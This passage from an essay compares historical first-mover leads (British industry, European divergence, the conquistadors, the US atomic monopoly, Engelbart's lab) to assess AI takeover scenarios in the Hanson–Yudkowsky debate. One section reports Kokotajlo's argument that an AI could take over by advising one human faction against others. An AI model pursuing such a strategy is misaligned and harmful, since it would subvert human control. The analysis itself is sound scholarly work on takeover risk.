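Germany reached Britain's 1860 index level of 64 between 1900 and 1913, so it was 40 to 53 years behind. But Britain's relative lead shrank. Its index was 4.3 times Germany's in 1860 and about 1.4 times in 1913.

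Britain's lead could shrink while the lag in years hardly changed because Britain's own growth had slowed. Its index grew by about 3.2% a year from 1830 to 1860, and at that rate it would be 4.8 times the index of a country 50 years behind. From 1880 to 1913 it grew by only about 0.85% a year, which lowers that ratio to 1.5. Both figures are close to the actual ratios between the two countries.

Britain's lead in coal output also shrank. According to the Fordham tables, Britain mined about 15 times as much coal and lignite as Germany in the early 1820s, four times as much in the early 1860s and 2.4 times as much in the early 1880s.

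Germany's total was larger by 1913 because it had more people, not because its factories had become much better than Britain's. Broadberry and Burhop (2007) found that manufacturing productivity was broadly similar in the two countries from 1871 to 1938, though Germany led in heavy industry.

The United States overtook Britain in output per industrial worker before it did in manufacturing per head. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industrial workers already produced 50% more than British ones in 1870 and twice as much by the First World War. In 1880 the United States still manufactured less than half as much per head as Britain.

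Works in Progress dates the start of British decline to the late nineteenth century, when growth in income per head fell from about 2% a year to about 1%. McCloskey finds little evidence that the Victorians failed, and notes that a leading country's share must fall as others learn. Their learning explains Britain's falling share well enough, but not why its own growth slowed, because German success didn't prevent British factories from improving.

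### Could Britain have done it alone?

Britain traded with its rivals while they were catching up. In *Made in America?*, Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2008) estimated how much of Britain's growth depended on this trade. They used a computable general equilibrium model, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market at once.

The model has three regions: Britain (only England in the 1760s), North America with the Caribbean, and the rest of the world. Each has its own land, labour and capital. The eight sectors include cotton textiles, iron and steel, coal and farming. Britain can't produce tropical goods such as raw cotton and sugar. Trade costs nothing, and each region's exports pay for its imports.

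Buyers regard the same good from two regions as similar but not identical, and the elasticity of substitution measures how readily they switch between the two. If it is 5 and American cotton becomes 1% more expensive relative to Indian cotton, buyers reduce their purchases of American cotton relative to Indian cotton by about 5%. Clark and colleagues used 5 for tropical goods and then tried 2 and 100.

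They fitted the model to data for the 1760s and again for the 1850s. To simulate the loss of a trading partner, they cut that region's land, labour and capital to a twentieth. Cutting them to zero would have made the price of the region's goods infinite, because each region's goods are unique in the model. The table shows how much worse off British consumers would have been.

| Trading partner nearly removed | Loss in the 1760s | Loss in the 1850s |
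|---|---|---|
| North America | under 2% | 1.6–3.6% |
| Rest of the world | 1.7% | over 10% |
| Both | under 4% | over 27% |

Losing America alone would have mattered little even in the 1850s, because other regions could have supplied cotton, sugar and timber. The American Civil War partly tested this in the early 1860s, when it cut off most of Britain's cotton. India, Egypt and Brazil sharply increased their exports, but British mills still suffered.

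If England had lost all its trading partners in the 1760s, its cotton production would have risen by about a quarter, because it still imported cotton cloth. By the 1850s the industry sold about 60% of its output abroad, and a much larger population needed foreign food and raw materials. Without trade, cotton output would then have fallen by almost three fifths and real wages by more than a third.

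Clark and colleagues conclude that without trade, British income per person would have risen by only 5% between the 1760s and 1850s, rather than the actual 45%. They seem to have taken about 27.5% off the 1850s income level, which was 1.45 times that of the 1760s, leaving 1.05. If so, the 5% is the difference between an England that could still trade in the 1760s and an isolated Britain in the 1850s. Isolating the country at both dates would give growth of about 9%, which is still very low.

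The calculation also appears to assume that British technology would have been just as good. A smaller cotton industry would have contributed less to total factor productivity, which is output for a given combination of labour, land and capital. In the paper's introduction, this effect lowers productivity growth from 0.4% to 0.22% a year, but in its results the reduction is 0.11 percentage points, which would leave growth at 0.29%.

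These effects are unusually large. The economic historian Knick Harley had earlier estimated that self-sufficiency would have cost Britain about 6% of national income in 1860. Some of the model's inputs are also rough, such as the assumption that incomes in the rest of the world were 40% of the British level in the 1850s. But the model is the same for both decades, and the contrast between them comes from how much more Britain depended on trade by the 1850s.

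The model suggests that Britain could not have become nearly so rich if it had kept industry, and its products, to itself. Hanson read a version of this work in 2008 and concluded, in *Britain Was Too Small*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the relevant unit was Western Europe. The model can't show whether Western Europe would have been large enough on its own, because its "rest of the world" combines France and Germany with India, China and Africa. It also doesn't estimate how Britain and its neighbours divided the gains.

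Trade spread some of the benefit. Clark and colleagues note that Britain passed much of its productivity gain on to its customers through cheaper goods. But they stress that British naval and military power had forced many of those markets open, so dependence on trade could coexist with very unequal power.

### Europe against the rest

Between 1750 and 1900, the combined share of world manufacturing held by Europe and the United States rose from 23% to 86%, while that of China and South Asia fell from 57% to 8%. This gap was still widening at the end of the 19th century, unlike Britain's lead over Germany.

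Much of the change came from growth in Europe and America, but Asia also lost industry outright. On Bairoch's index, manufacturing per head fell from 8 to 3 in China and from 7 to 2 in India between 1750 and 1913. In *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* (2005), Clingingsmith and Williamson describe how India, once a major textile exporter, had lost its whole export market and much of its home market by the mid-nineteenth century. They also examine local causes, including political fragmentation in the eighteenth century, so British machines don't account for all of Europe's gain on India.

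Western Europe's share of total output rose much less than its share of manufacturing, and its share of population hardly rose. Maddison's estimates follow.

| Western Europe's share of | 1500 | 1820 | 1913 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 13% | 13% | 15% | 6% |
| World output | 18% | 23% | 33% | 20% |

The early output figures are uncertain. They depend on how countries' incomes are set relative to one another in a benchmark year, and *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) compares three ways of doing this. Historians also disagree about the starting point. McCloskey follows those who think the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until around 1800, while others think Europe was already ahead.

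The later divergence is much clearer. By Maddison's figures, British income per head was 2.3 times South Asia's in 1700, 3.2 times in 1820 and 7.3 times in 1913. Even if the 1700 ratio is far off, the gap widened greatly. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which announces the latest revision of the data, dates the world economy's acceleration to after 1820, although some regions had grown earlier.

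Europeans gained even more in territory. By a widely repeated estimate, they and their settler descendants controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. The 1800 figure includes Siberia and much of the Americas, which Europeans had taken before they industrialised. Most of the later gains were in Africa and Asia, where steamships, railways and mass-produced guns made conquest much easier. Britain also gained much more land than its neighbours. At its largest, just after the First World War, its empire covered about a quarter of the world's land.

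### Counting descendants

Hanson's estimate for industry counts descendants, and by that measure the gain was small. He estimates that their share of world population rose from 18% in 1500 to at most 50% in 2008, which multiplies the odds by no more than 4.6. He also says the share grew by a factor of less than 2.5, which would put the 2008 figure below 45%.

*History of Transition Inequality* gives no source for the 18%. That figure is close to Maddison's estimate of Western Europe's share of output in 1500, but well above his estimate of 13% for its share of population. If 13% is right, reaching 50% would multiply the share by 3.8 and the odds by 6.7.

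The 50% figure is a bigger problem because its meaning is unclear. It might refer to everyone with at least one Western European ancestor from 1500. Nobody has counted these people, and they could be more or less than half of humanity. If it instead refers to the share of humanity's total ancestry that comes from the Western Europeans of 1500, the true share can't be anywhere near half.

We can use where people live today to set an upper limit on the share of the world's ancestry that comes from the Western Europeans of 1500. Western Europe has about 6% of the world's population, and the Americas and Oceania have about 14%, so the share would be 20% if everyone there had only Western European ancestors. But hundreds of millions of them have Indigenous American, African, Asian or Eastern European ancestry, and too few people of Western European descent live elsewhere to make up the difference.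 This share has therefore risen by a factor of about 1.5 at most since 1500, and may not have risen at all.

Some of that possible gain also came before industry. Spain and Portugal colonised much of the Americas in the sixteenth century, and enormous numbers of the people already living there died.

Comparing odds shows how much the result depends on the measure.

| Measure | Start | End | Odds multiplied by |
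|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry share of the Western Europeans of 1500, upper limit | 13% (1500) | 20% (today) | 1.7 |
| World output, Western Europe | 18% (1500) | 33% (1913) | 2.2 |
| Descendants of Western Europeans, Hanson's upper limit | 18% (1500) | 50% (2008) | 4.6 |
| Land under European or settler control | 35% (1800) | 84% (1914) | 10 |
| World manufacturing, Europe and the United States | 23% (1750) | 86% (1900) | 20 |

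The groups and dates vary from row to row, so small differences mean little. But the gain in manufacturing was clearly of a very different size from the gain in ancestry.

The populations of industrial countries grew rapidly for a few generations, and then families began to have fewer children while incomes continued to rise. Meanwhile, better medicine and higher food production spread to the rest of the world and let its population grow faster.

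### Why incomes diverged when machines could travel

A technology can arrive in a country long before most people there use it. By 1900, a manufacturer almost anywhere could buy a steam engine or a spinning machine. India had mechanised cotton mills, and McCloskey notes that machine-made cotton became Mumbai's staple industry. Yet India's score for manufacturing per head was still only 2 in 1913.

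Suppose a machine lets a spinner produce ten times as much. If 5% of a country's spinners have one, average output per spinner is 1.45 times what it was before. If 80% have one, it is 8.2 times as high. Two countries can therefore both have the machine while one produces more than five times as much per spinner as the other. This makes the copying lag for industry hard to define, because it could end when the first factory opens or when most workers have modern equipment, perhaps a century later.

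A long lag matters a great deal when incomes grow at industrial rates. If a follower is *L* years behind the leader on the same path, and income per head grows at a rate *g* each year, the leader will be richer by a factor of

(1 + *g*)^*L*.

With growth of 1.5% a year, roughly Britain's rate from 1850 to 1870, a country 50 years ahead of another is about twice as rich. A country 100 years ahead is 4.4 times as rich, and one 150 years ahead is 9.3 times as rich. Germany's lag of about half a century was therefore tolerable, but countries that lagged three times as long fell very far behind.

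Several things slowed the spread of machines outside Europe and its settler countries. A manufacturer in India had more difficulty obtaining tacit knowledge than one in France, who could more easily hire British workers. Falling freight costs brought cheap factory goods to places whose own workshops could not compete, and many of these places specialised in crops and raw materials instead. McCloskey also cites the economist Richard Easterlin, who emphasised the lack of widespread education.

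Catching up came late for most poor countries. The economist Bénétrix traces the start of rapid industrialisation in these countries to the late nineteenth century and its peak to 1950–1973. Between 1920 and 1990, long after Germany and the United States had caught up with Britain, less industrialised countries tended to increase manufacturing per head faster than more industrialised ones.

McCloskey is more optimistic, arguing that a poor country can catch up with the West in about two generations by taking existing inventions "off the shelf". She quotes the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who gives about four decades for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. By the end of the nineteenth century, Japan had begun to maintain its share of world manufacturing, which was 2.4% in both 1880 and 1900, while China's fell by half.

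These are the successful cases, and the four decades are counted from when each country began a determined effort to industrialise. South Korea's lag was about two centuries if counted from the beginning of industry in Britain. McCloskey attributes most of the earlier delay to bad government and the lack of economic liberty. That explanation fits China under central planning, but Goldstone credits "firm government direction" for the successes. The high point in Bénétrix's account also came when many governments were restricting economic liberty by shielding their industries from imports, although those policies may not have caused the growth.

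### A lead soon shared or the conquest of the world

McCloskey considers Europe's lead temporary. China was ahead in 1500, and Europeans had borrowed many of its inventions. By her account, papermaking took about 1,500 years to reach the West, while the gun took only 50. Europe then led for a while, and others are now borrowing from it. She rejects comparing economic growth to a race, because "beaten" countries such as Britain and the Netherlands are richer than ever.

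This is a good argument about living standards, but a takeover is about relative wealth and power. A country can get richer every year and still lose control of its affairs to a faster-growing neighbour. McCloskey argues that military dominance comes from wealth and, on the whole, does not create it. Even if she is right, industrial wealth could still have made conquest possible.

A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias argues the opposite, that although no blacksmith invented industry and used it to take over the world, the continent of Europe "pretty much did". This is a fair description of 1914, when Europeans and their descendants controlled most of the world's land and made most of its manufactured goods. Even then, no single government was in charge, and the rival European powers fought two world wars over the next three decades.

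European control did not last in most of Africa and Asia. Indians remained the overwhelming majority in India under British rule, and Britain left in 1947, less than two centuries after it began to conquer the country. Most other colonies became independent over the next 30 years. In North America and Australia, settlers displaced most of the earlier inhabitants, much as farmers had displaced foragers in Europe, and the settlers' descendants still hold the land.

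## Small groups with a head start: the conquistadors, the atomic bomb and Engelbart's computer tools

Spain conquered the two largest empires in the Americas more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and each conquest began with a few hundred soldiers. Spaniards, Aztecs and Incas all lived by farming, so these conquests show what a small group with a lead could do without a transition to a new form of economic growth. Two later groups had a lead but did not take over. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California was years ahead of most others in computer tools in the 1960s.

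### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in Tenochtitlan, its island capital. These figures and those for the later battles come from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who took them from encyclopedia articles. The numbers for the local armies are rough.

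Cortés fought some of the peoples he met on the way inland and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. In November 1519 he entered Tenochtitlan and soon afterwards took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. The expedition was illegal, and in 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with about twice as many men to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. When he returned, the capital was in revolt. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses.

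They recovered in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, and the city fell that August. By then Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards made up at most 1.2% of the army that took the city.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with even fewer men, 168 soldiers, just as a civil war between two royal brothers was ending. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet him at Cajamarca that November. The Spaniards ambushed and killed Atahualpa's retinue, captured him, and gave orders through him for several months before executing him. They then allied with some Inca generals, took the capital of Cuzco, and ruled through puppet emperors.

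One of these puppets, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves. Pizarro had captured the emperor in an afternoon, but the Spaniards did not secure the empire until the last Inca stronghold fell in 1572, 40 years later.

### Are the conquests precedents for takeover?

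Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors show that a group can conquer everyone else without having more power than all of them combined, contrary to a simple model of conquest. The conquistadors had a tiny fraction of the power in the regions they invaded, knew little about those regions at first, and quarrelled among themselves. Their weapons were better but not overwhelmingly better, since soldiers in armour could still die and gunpowder was scarce. He concludes that a modest advantage is occasionally enough, and that an AI system might therefore take over without vastly superior technology, for example by advising one human faction against the others.

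He supports this with a third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who from 1506 led a Portuguese campaign to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. Afonso usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, and his enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. Disease and civil war played no part in his success. But Portugal had better ships, and Afonso wanted only harbours. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513. His case shows that small forces could win without an epidemic, though it offers little evidence of how they could rule millions of people.

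Kokotajlo argues that weapons were not enough. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, because he thinks they would have lacked experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Portugal had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. Atahualpa had no comparable example from which to learn that his guests might kidnap him.

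This is plausible for Atahualpa's capture, but the technological gap in the Americas was wider than "modest" suggests. The Aztecs and Incas had no iron weapons or horses, and the Aztecs' volcanic glass blades could do little against steel armour. At Cajamarca, 168 men killed thousands of people in a few hours, apparently without losing a soldier. An advantage this large could win a battle and still not be enough to hold a country.

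The Spaniards needed local allies. Tlaxcala and other states supplied nearly all the soldiers in the final siege, and had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone. From Tlaxcala's point of view, a large coalition that had recruited some useful foreigners won the war. The surviving accounts probably understate the allies' role. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, points out that the conquistadors' letters and memoirs present the invasion as a just war, and the conquistadors also had an interest in claiming the credit. Yet the Spaniards ended up ruling Mexico, in violation of the treaties they had signed with their allies. This supports Kokotajlo's argument, because a minority within a coalition took control of it.

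Disease helps to explain the conquistadors' success. Several readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that epidemics, more than weapons or cunning, had destroyed the American states. He replied that smallpox reached Mexico only with the force sent to arrest Cortés, that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought ferociously. These are good points about the siege, but the epidemic also killed Moctezuma's successor while the Aztecs were preparing their defence. In Peru, a disease, probably smallpox, had apparently killed the previous emperor before Pizarro arrived, and the emperor's death led to the civil war.

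We can test the objection with simple arithmetic. If Cortés began with a thousandth of his enemy's troops and disease killed nine tenths of the enemy, he would still have had only a hundredth as many troops as they did. But a state that loses most of its people, including its commanders and officials, may be unable to use the strength it has left. Kokotajlo concedes that, if disease was important, the lesson would be that a moderate lead and general chaos can together be enough. Disease mattered even more after the conquest. By most estimates, Mexico's population fell by 80% or more within a century, which left Cortés's former allies much less able to resist.

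Kokotajlo also denies that he has picked out the lucky cases, and says that the conquistadors had few failures. But some expeditions failed disastrously. Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four of them survived. The last independent Maya kingdom did not fall until 1697. The Spaniards won fastest where they could capture an emperor and take over an administration that already collected taxes and labour, which a few hundred men could not do where power was scattered.

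In Chile, the Mapuche had time to copy the Spanish. A young Mapuche named Lautaro served the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and learned how his cavalry fought. He escaped, and in 1553 he led the army that defeated and killed Valdivia. Within a few decades the Mapuche had large numbers of horses, and most of their land stayed independent until the late nineteenth century. The Spanish had the same steel and experience in Chile as elsewhere, so their lead was decisive only where they could win before the other side adapted.

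### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan three weeks later. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. The group with the head start was small only relative to the world, since Americans were about 6% of the world's population.

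Predictions of how long a rival would take to copy the bomb varied widely. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had predicted that a capable rival could catch up in three or four years. In July 1949, less than two months before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

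Espionage shortened the lag, though probably not by much. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but their superiors preferred the American one because they knew it would work. A common estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so the American monopoly could otherwise have lasted five or six years.

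Even with spies, the Soviet Union had to find its own uranium ore and build its own factories, including a reactor to make plutonium. Its first production reactor started only in 1948. It also learned a great deal without spying. Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work, and a few days later the American government published a general account of how it had organised the project and which methods had succeeded. Knowing which methods work can help a rival avoid many expensive dead ends.

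The United States did propose a form of world control by agreement. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations to create an authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the mines. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted all countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and arrange controls later. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

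In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should be ready to threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. President Truman's government never adopted such a policy. The United States had just finished a world war, and its armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947.

It is also doubtful that threats would have worked, because the arsenal was very small at first:

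| Middle of the year (1945: end of the year) | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity and kill as many as 2.7 million people. They did not expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost around 27 million people in the Second World War and gone on fighting.

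Stalin did not behave as if he faced an irresistible power. He blockaded the western sectors of Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. The Americans supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but those bombers could not carry atomic weapons.

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said the bomb briefly gave one country "a supreme military advantage". That is true of any single battle in which the United States might have used it, but at the rate the country was building bombs, four years was too short to turn that advantage into control of the Soviet Union. The slow rate was partly a choice. A government determined to dominate the world would presumably have kept its army and built bombs much faster, so we can't infer from the small arsenal how far such a government could have got.

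### UberTool, an imaginary firm

Hanson accepts that small teams have sometimes gained power suddenly, but he doubts that any has done so through tools that improve one another. To make the idea precise, he imagined a firm called UberTool. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Tools can form a loop, as when A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the loop is short and each link is strong, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while. Hanson thinks such bursts usually run out, and that at most three in human history have substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

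UberTool has found a promising set of such tools. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements secret and uses them to make its own developers more productive. Once its costs are low enough, it plans to expand suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

A commenter under *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, a later collection of links to these posts, answered that the atomic bomb was an "ubertool", demonstrated twice in Japan in August 1945. The bomb was a sudden source of power, but it doesn't fit Hanson's definition because owning one doesn't help anyone design a better bomb or build a cheaper factory.

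### Engelbart's plan and what became of it

The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) proposed using computers to help people understand and solve complex problems. He treated a person as part of a system with four kinds of aid: physical tools, language, methods and training. He expected that improving any one of them would lead to improvements in the others. He gave the example of an architect who designs a building on a screen, views it from any angle, and asks the computer whether sunlight from a window will dazzle drivers on the road below.

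Engelbart planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use the increased ability to pursue further ones, a method he called bootstrapping. He therefore recommended starting with tools for computer programmers, who could then write better tools. According to Bardini and Friedewald's *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002), his group built each tool, tested it on themselves and refined it, which also let the military agencies funding them see results quickly.

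On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated his computer system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Using a mouse and a five-finger keyset, he edited text, followed links between documents and held a video conference. Most of the audience had never seen anything like it. By 1969 he had a team of about 30 who used the system every day.

The team's next step was to win users outside the laboratory. In 1967 Engelbart had volunteered to run the information centre for the ARPANET, the military-funded computer network that preceded the internet. He hoped people on the network would adopt his system and so join the next round of bootstrapping, but most of them wanted a library. His system had its own electronic mail and a permanent, searchable journal, which collected more than 30,000 entries in five years, but neither feature spread beyond the laboratory. Other people on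 the network used simpler, less powerful mail programs that were already available.

Meanwhile, several of Engelbart's most experienced engineers left in 1970 and 1971 for the copier company Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In 1972 Engelbart ordered the remaining staff to attend weekly discussion groups of at least two hours, meant to develop them as people and as an organisation. Bardini and Friedewald think the resulting crisis may partly explain why the group's technical contribution to the network fell that year. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. His institute later sold the system to a commercial computing company.

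Engelbart's ideas were much more successful than his laboratory. Engineers at Xerox PARC built a personal computer with a mouse in 1973, and Apple brought the mouse to a mass market with the Macintosh in 1984. Much of the knowledge moved with the people who had it, as it did when British artisans took spinning methods abroad. Being first did not help Xerox much, because other firms sold most of the computers that followed.

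### Why the tools did not take off

Hanson's explanation is again that tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. He doubts it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. The laboratory's history fits this well. Its thirty people invented the mouse, but they could not discover by themselves what millions of office workers would find convenient, and they had trouble persuading even other computer scientists to try their system.

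Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but he puts the failure down to how little the tools improved the minds that used them. Suppose that each gain in ability leads to a further gain *k* times as large. If *k* is below 1, a first gain *g* eventually adds up to

*g* / (1 − *k*).

A first gain of 10% grows to only about 11% if *k* is 0.1, to 100% if *k* is 0.9, and without limit if *k* is 1 or more. The idea comes from nuclear physics, where *k* is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's *k* was far below 1.

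He gives two reasons. The first is that the computer helped with only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting is much easier than retyping a page, but most of the effort of writing goes into thinking of good sentences, and computers of the time didn't help with that. If Engelbart overestimated the effort spent dealing with the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would turn out to be 2%.

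The second reason is that most progress came from outside. A laboratory that produces only 1% of the advances it uses, and becomes 50% better at producing them, speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%. It still has to wait for other firms to make faster chips. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a team's first gain of 50% leads to a further 10% and then 1%. Multiplied together, these gains make the team about 67% more productive, so 30 people do the work of 50. If the outside world has a thousand times as many people working on the same problems, it is still 600 times as productive as the team.

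Hanson objected that modern computers had surely made office workers more than 10% more productive, and asked why only changes to the mind should count as self-improving. Yudkowsky answered that most office work doesn't produce better tools, so gains in that work don't lead to further improvements in the tools. He joked that things would have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

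Engelbart's case can't settle the argument, because nobody measured *k* in his laboratory and both explanations predict that a team of 30 people in 1970 would fail. Their predictions would differ for a tool that could do most of the thinking itself. On Yudkowsky's account, such a tool could bring much more of the work inside one project and push *k* above 1. On Hanson's account, it would still need a vast number of small insights, many of which come only from use.

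Engelbart was also unusually unlikely to attempt world domination. He demonstrated his inventions in public, offered them to other laboratories and never suggested that his team might take over anything. He was nonetheless ambitious. Bernstein (2024), in *Bootstrapping*, a review of Bardini's book about the group, describes him as unworried that his research might lead to a singularity, a runaway growth of intelligence. Engelbart wanted everyone to have the tools, and Yudkowsky grants that he largely succeeded with the mouse.

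### Lead, lag and intent

Cortés needed 28 months to get from the coast to the ruins of Tenochtitlan. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted nearly twice as long and produced no empire, so the length of a lead in years explains little by itself. To produce a takeover, a lead has to be long compared with the time its holder needs to turn it into control.

| Case | Copying lag | What would have turned the lead into control |
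|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Peru | decades for horses, longer for making steel | capturing a ruler and winning local allies, within a few years |
| Atomic bomb | about four years | many more bombs and probably an occupying army |
| Engelbart's tools | about five years, from the 1968 demonstration to PARC's computer | no clear route |

The Spaniards could move quickly because the means of control already existed. The Aztecs' enemies had armies, and the Incas had roads, storehouses and officials. The United States had nothing similar in the Soviet Union, so it could have used the bomb to destroy cities but not to govern them. Engelbart's lead gave him no power over anyone, since people who did not like his system could ignore it.

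Intent mattered as well. Cortés and Pizarro went to conquer, while Truman's government mainly wanted to contain its rival and Engelbart wanted to share his work. Wanting to dominate was not enough, since Narváez and Valdivia wanted it too. It is harder to say how often a group could have taken over but didn't want to. The United States after 1945 is the most likely example among these cases, but its leaders neither tried to impose their rule nor built the forces for it, so we don't know whether they could have succeeded.

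## Has the first mover's advantage shrunk with each transition?

Hanson claimed in *History of Transition Inequality* that first movers had gained a smaller advantage in each successive transition, and he hoped the pattern would continue. In his account, inequality was huge among the first multicellular organisms, and later humans almost completely replaced earlier ones. He estimated that invading farmers then contributed only 20–50% of the later population, and that the Western Europeans who started industry multiplied their share of descendants by less than 2.5.

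The table compares the cases. The conquistadors, the atomic bomb and Engelbart's tools are missing because none of them was a transition.

| Case | First mover | Unit of competition | Share before and after | Main way of spread | Independent origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular life | line of the last universal common ancestor | lineage | unknown before, 100% after | displacement, perhaps by chance | one surviving, others possible |
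| Multicellular bodies | unknown | lineage | unknown | repeated invention | dozens |
| Humans among mammals | early human lineage | species | by weight, under 0.1% just before farming, over a third today | displacement | one known |
| Humans outside Africa | people who left Africa 60,000–40,000 years ago | people | 0% before, 97–99% of ancestry after | displacement | unclear, since Neanderthals may also have had cumulative culture |
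| Farming in Europe | farmers from Anatolia | people | 0% before, 70–100% of ancestry after in most places | displacement | at least 11 worldwide |
| Farming worldwide | several centres | region | unknown, but no centre supplied most later people | repeated invention, displacement and copying | at least 11 |
| Industry within Europe | Britain | country | 10% of manufacturing in 1750, 43% in 1860, 35% in 1900 | copying | one |
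| Industry worldwide | Western Europe | region | 13% of ancestry in 1500, at most 20% today | copying, with conquest and settlement | one |

The two oldest cases can't support a trend, because the line of the last universal common ancestor may have outlasted its rivals by chance, and dozens of lineages share the success of multicellular organisms. A day after the post on inequality, Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* listed the transitions as animal brains, humans, farming and industry, but by 2023 he counted only the last three. The claim depends on those three because they have usable figures.

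### Descendants

Measured by ancestry, the first movers' gains do decline, though farming was closer to a takeover than Hanson thought. The people who left Africa achieved a 97–99% share and the farmers 70–100%, so in parts of Europe farmers replaced foragers as thoroughly as *Homo sapiens* had replaced Neanderthals. But a 70% share means the newcomers' ancestry outweighs the locals' by only 2.3 to 1, compared with 32 to 1 for a 97% share.

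The biggest drop in the first mover's advantage comes at different transitions depending on whether the comparison covers Europe or the whole world. Within Europe, farming looks much like the earlier human expansion. Worldwide, farming looks very different, because one population in the earlier expansion supplied nearly all the ancestry outside Africa, and no farming centre came close to that.

Hanson used regional figures for farming and a worldwide figure for industry, which makes the last step of his trend hard to trust. Regional figures for the industrial era would vary enormously, since European settlers displaced most of the earlier inhabitants of Australia but the British left very few descendants in India.

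### Income and power

Hanson limited his claim to descendants and granted that the first industrial countries had gained more in output. The first movers' lead in income was larger with industry than with farming. Early farmers can't have stayed several times richer than foragers for long, because population soon grew with the food supply. By contrast, British income per head was 7.3 times South Asia's in 1913.

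Nobody can measure the power of early farmers, but it did not reach far. The farmers who took over Europe had no influence on the people domesticating plants in the Americas. By 1914, European states and settlers controlled about 84% of the world's land. The leading group's power over the rest of humanity therefore grew between the two transitions, even as its gain in descendants shrank. Most colonies in Africa and Asia were independent again within about 60 years, so the 1914 figure overstates the lasting gain.

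### Britain or Western Europe

The first mover's gain in ancestry still shrinks across the transitions if Britain, rather than Western Europe, is treated as the first mover. Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together have about 6% of the world's people. Even if all these people had only British ancestors, which is far from true, the British of 1700 would have gone from 1.4% of humanity to about 6% of its ancestry. That is a larger multiple than Western Europe could have achieved, but far smaller than the farmers' rise from none of Europe's ancestry to most of it.

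Britain and Western Europe also end up in a similar position in output. The ratio of Britain's output to everyone else's rose 3.3-fold between 1700 and 1870, but by 2001 it was only 1.1 times its 1700 level. Western Europe's ratio in 2001 was also about 1.1 times its 1500 level.

Whether Britain or Western Europe counts as the first mover in industry matters more for a fair comparison with farming. The Anatolians whose descendants spread into Europe had taken up farming later than people in the Fertile Crescent, much as Belgium and Germany took up industry later than Britain. Counting Western Europe therefore treats the two transitions alike, since both groups include early copiers.

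### Did small founding populations take over each time?

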